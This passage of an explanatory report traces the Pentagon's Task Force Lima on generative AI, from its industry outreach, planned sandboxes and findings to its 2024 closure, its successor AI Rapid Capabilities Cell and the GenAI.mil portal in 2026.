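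Costa noted in her memo that her office was taking part in Task Force Lima. Lugo knew about the pause in advance and said he had no reason to try to change it. The task force could therefore share information and propose the most permissive rule the department would accept, but it could not impose one rule on everyone. The services continued to write their own rules. The Marine Corps' *NAVMC 5239.1* (2024), which gives guidance on developing and using generative AI, came out in December 2024, the month the task force closed.

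### Industry and the planned test environments

The task force was not building models, so it needed companies to fix the faults it found. From 6 September to 9 October 2023, the CDAO ran a request for information on threats to LLMs, ways to ensure their accuracy and privacy, and ways to cut computing costs. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO did not intend to award contracts from the replies. Lugo counted more than 120 responses, while the CDAO's November slides listed 103 white papers, perhaps because some replies were not white papers.

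At a "Challenge Day" on 27 September, the team presented nearly 250 people from industry and academia with problems to solve, including hallucination. By March, Lugo said these contacts had brought the department's knowledge of what companies were developing to within a week or two of the latest technology. He was not referring to the tools its staff could use.

Lugo planned "sandboxes", isolated environments where staff could try approved models on real department data while the team collected measurements. He called the world outside the Pentagon the "wild", the Pentagon itself the "zoo" and the sandboxes the "cages" within the zoo. The newest models were in the wild, and a copy brought into a cage soon went out of date. He challenged companies to solve this problem.

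In February 2024, Lugo said that a sandbox would open within 30 days and that people asked him about it "at least twice a day", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*. It had still not opened at the start of April. Lugo, who no longer gave a date, told DefenseScoop that the plans were ready and Congress had just approved the year's funding, but the office would have to wait before it could spend the money.

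## How much of the mandate was carried out?

Lugo's team finished its report, but the public has seen only a summary. Radha Plumb, who had succeeded Martell as head of the CDAO, told reporters on 11 December 2024 that the group had submitted "a detailed report" and that the department was releasing the executive summary, according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. That summary, the department's account of its own work, is the main evidence of what the task force achieved.

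The CDAO introduced the report as covering the task force's accomplishments and findings "along the five objectives" in Hicks's memo. It then listed the objectives but never stated what the task force had done under each.

The summary also cites a national security memorandum on AI that the White House released in late October 2024, about two months after the task force's report was due, so the CDAO wrote or revised at least part of the summary after that deadline. In October, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was reviewing the group's findings to align the department's investments with government policy.

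### The five objectives

After the task force closed, Lugo added some details in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, and the CDAO's web page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* offers several related documents. Together with the task force's earlier activities, these sources allow a rough comparison with the memo.

| Objective | What the public record shows | What remains unknown |
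|---|---|---|
| Accelerate promising initiatives and joint solutions | The group analysed hundreds of use cases. Units were running pilots by late 2024. | Which pilots the group sped up, and whether any became a joint system |
| Federate separate efforts into a community of practice | Lugo counted more than 800 members across the department, academia and industry. | How many took an active part, and whether any duplicate projects merged |
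| Evaluate solutions from doctrine to policy | The CDAO published general findings on technology, skills, computing power and policy. | How any single tool fared under the eight headings |
| Drive education and responsible use | The group wrote interim guidance. The CDAO published a toolkit and a glossary. | How many people the group trained, and whether they made fewer mistakes |
| Coordinate dealings with outsiders | The group questioned industry and held its Challenge Day. The department took part in work on security standards with other agencies. | What foreign partners and civil society contributed |

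The community of practice is the best documented result. In November 2023, Lugo had close to 500 contacts, all inside the department. The later figure suggests growth, but it also includes outsiders. He told GovCIO Media & Research that his team gave units material to help them decide but "would not make decisions for anyone", which fits the limited authority in Hicks's memo.

There is much less evidence that the task force accelerated particular projects. The CDAO credited many of the pilots to "visionary leaders with deep technical knowledge" who could work with commercial developers, but did not name a pilot that the task force had started or rescued. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon’s AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*, Plumb cited a translation service built on an LLM as an example of the office's progress that year. The Defense Innovation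 Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, had found the service, and the CDAO arranged a contract so that users in two military services would not have to wait two years for their own budgets. Plumb did not mention a role for Task Force Lima.

The sandboxes were also late. Lugo had expected one to open by March 2024, but when the task force closed in December, Plumb was still planning them for the new year.

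Two other products are missing from the CDAO's page, which offers the toolkit, the glossary and the executive summary. One is the maturity model that Streilein had hoped to release by June 2024, which the office may have kept internal. The other is Lugo's planned classification guide for LLMs. In December, the CDAO listed the problem the guide was meant to address as a subject for continued research, but did not mention a guide.

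The CDAO's publications and the press coverage on the closure mention no assessment of the task force by auditors, Congress or independent researchers. One may exist, but for now the judgments on the group's performance come from its commander and the head of its parent office.

### What the task force found

The first finding was that generative AI had many possible uses in operations and administration, but units would have to experiment to realise them. Units running pilots already faced "substantial challenges", especially when they tried to expand small trials.

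Technical limits made generative AI unsuitable for some tasks. The CDAO listed hallucinations, security weaknesses, the difficulty of explaining a model's output and a shortage of good testing methods. It wrote that the technology "will never be perfect" and that leaders should use it only where it suits the work. Lugo also named false negatives, where a tool misses something that is there, as when his email summary left out the meeting with the boss.

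The department was also short of skilled people, and even its most advanced pilots lacked computing resources. The CDAO called the cost of computing and the long time needed for training a significant barrier. A pilot for 20 planners may run on borrowed capacity that would fail if 20,000 people used the tool on the same morning.

The last finding concerned purchasing and security approval. The department's buying rules suit hardware, which changes slowly once the military has accepted it, but a company may replace an LLM within months. Tests of the old version do not show how the new one behaves, so testing has to continue as long as the tool is in use.

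An official must also grant a system an authority to operate (ATO), a formal acceptance of its security risks, before it can run on a military network. Even if Stackhouse's command had an ATO for its planning tool, another command might still need its own. The CDAO wanted ATOs that the whole department would accept. It already kept a dashboard showing which LLM platforms had approval, so commands could at least see what others had cleared.

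Martell had warned about hallucinations in May 2023, before the task force existed. The findings about computing power and approvals are more useful because they came from units that had tried to deploy tools. But the CDAO published no figures on how many pilots ran short of computing power or how long approvals took, so outsiders cannot tell which obstacle delayed units most.

### Eight tasks for existing offices

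The CDAO's first recommendation was to keep running pilots and give them computing power, provisional security approvals for LLM services on the main commercial clouds, and their own test teams. The second was to rely on industry and academia for most improvements and reserve military research for needs that commercial products did not meet. The third was to help the best pilots grow by simplifying policy, teaching more of the force about AI, and buying computing capacity, including for classified work.

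It also recommended closing the task force "as an independent unit" and dividing the remaining work into eight tasks. It gave the CDAO primary responsibility for every task and named other offices to support each one.

| Task, led by the CDAO | Supporting offices |
|---|---|
| Support test environments and exercises for pilots | DIU; combatant commands |
| Follow and adopt new generative AI and ways of testing it | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
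| Work on security standards with other agencies, and on affordable solutions for small vendors | CIO; acquisition; policy; intelligence and security |
| Research classification problems and expand secure in-house chatbots | CIO; intelligence and security |
| Write and fund a strategy for buying generative AI | DIU; CIO |
| Develop guidelines and make policies consistent | Policy |
| Speed up ATOs, possibly with generative AI | CIO |
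| Share knowledge and sustain the community of practice | Military departments |

The CDAO called this a "federation" of the work, but it kept the lead on every task and gave other offices supporting roles. It also left out some offices that would seem to belong. Hicks's memo had made the acquisition office responsible for overseeing acquisition strategies, yet that office is not listed for the task of writing one. The research and engineering office, another of Hicks's five partners, is not listed for any task. Neither is Personnel and Readiness, although the CDAO recommended more education. The public text gives no deadline for any of the eight tasks.

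### Why did the group close in December 2024?

In July 2024, Plumb said the report was in its "final stages" and due in August (DiNardo, 2024, *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'*). From August, DefenseScoop asked several Pentagon spokespeople for an interview with Lugo or a colleague, without success. It also asked about the final report's status, the group's other deliverables and whether the task force would evolve or dissolve in February 2025.

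The department's spokesperson replied by email in October, defending the flexible timetable and promising more details on the findings by the end of the year. The department provided those details in December. But the spokesperson's email did not directly address the other deliverables, and the executive summary does not list them.

Plumb presented the closure, 16 months after Hicks's memo, as a sign of success. She said the department had planned for 18 months, but the group had made enough progress "within 12 months" for the department to start carrying out its recommendations. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) inferred that the group submitted its report in August and that officials spent the next four months preparing its successor. The task force finished ahead of the 18-month plan but was late by the deadlines Breaking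 Defense had reported in 2023, under which its recommendations on use cases were due by the end of March 2024. It may have made some of them internally by then.

The presidential transition may also explain the timing. Breaking Defense pointed out that a full 18-month term would have ended after Biden's appointees, including Plumb, had left office. Plumb told DefenseScoop that the CDAO could not "lose time during a baton pass between administrations". She was discussing a wider reorganisation of the office, which included the new unit.

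### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On the same day, the department replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO managed with the DIU. The cell was to test each tool in quick experiments, assess whether people used it and whether it could scale, and buy it for wider use if the results justified it.

It inherited a shorter version of the use-case inventory. The task force had looked at "hundreds of AI workflows and tasks", Plumb said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, and had sorted them into 15 areas:

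- **Warfighting (eight areas):** intelligence; cyber operations; information operations; logistics; planning of operations; command and control, including help with decisions; developing and testing weapons; uncrewed and autonomous systems.
- **Enterprise management (seven areas):** financial systems; human resources; enterprise logistics and supply chain; health care information; legal analysis and compliance; procurement; software development and cybersecurity.

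The areas on the list are broad, and the task force had not necessarily found a tool that worked in each one. Two of the cell's first four pilots were to cover warfighting and two enterprise management, according to Clark's *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell*.

Plumb planned to spend $100 million from the research and development budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025:

- **$40 million** for small and non-traditional companies working on generative AI. About 400 had applied, and she expected to make the awards in mid-January 2025.
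- **$35 million** for the four pilots, which would run in 90-day increments.
- **$20 million** for computing power and sandboxes, one each with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Two would open in January and two by the summer.
- **$5 million** for more trials in the Global Information Dominance Experiments.

The clearest official credit to Task Force Lima is for helping the AI rapid capabilities cell get started. In Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, Plumb said the task force had defined how pilots should work and helped identify use cases and "key customers", which allowed the cell to start buying tools and setting up sandboxes. She was praising her own office's work, but the cell did adopt the task force's 15 areas as its priorities. The cell also had money for pilots, whereas the public text of Hicks's memo gave the task force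 no budget.

Some of the task force's leaders joined the cell, which reported directly to the head of the CDAO. The office changed the name of the algorithmic warfare group, which had chaired the task force, to Enterprise Platform Services. Lugo moved to "another priority initiative" that the department did not identify.

### Generative AI at the Pentagon in 2026

The department launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI tools for its whole workforce, on 9 December 2025. The first model available was Google's Gemini for Government (CDAO, 2025, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*). Versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had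 used the portal and that about 500,000 used generative AI "pretty much every day". He said roughly 80,000 had been using the technology when the second Trump administration took office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official that same week, so Mazol may have been using an older count.

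In 2023, Hicks considered most commercial LLM products too immature to meet the department's ethical principles, and the interim guidance kept non-public data out of public chatbots. GenAI.mil partly addresses the concern about data, because its models run in an environment approved for sensitive unclassified data. That approval does not establish that a model's answers are true or traceable. In June 2026, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described a less cautious approach, saying that the rules on using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that at least one senior Army official and their office wondered whether hackers had created the pop-up announcing the portal. Computing power remains scarce. "We don't have the capacity," the CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said in September. None of these officials credited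 Task Force Lima with GenAI.mil. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force is phasing out NIPRGPT, one of the in-house chatbots that the CDAO had wanted to expand in 2024.

In May 2026, the CDAO set up a separate GenAI.mil Task Force as a 180-day pilot led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Its experts work inside operational units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, to build AI into the units' daily tasks. On 13 November, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Stanley still leads it. The leadership page of the office's new website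 lists only his post and his deputy's, and Pentagon spokespeople did not provide an up-to-date account of its structure when asked that month (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).
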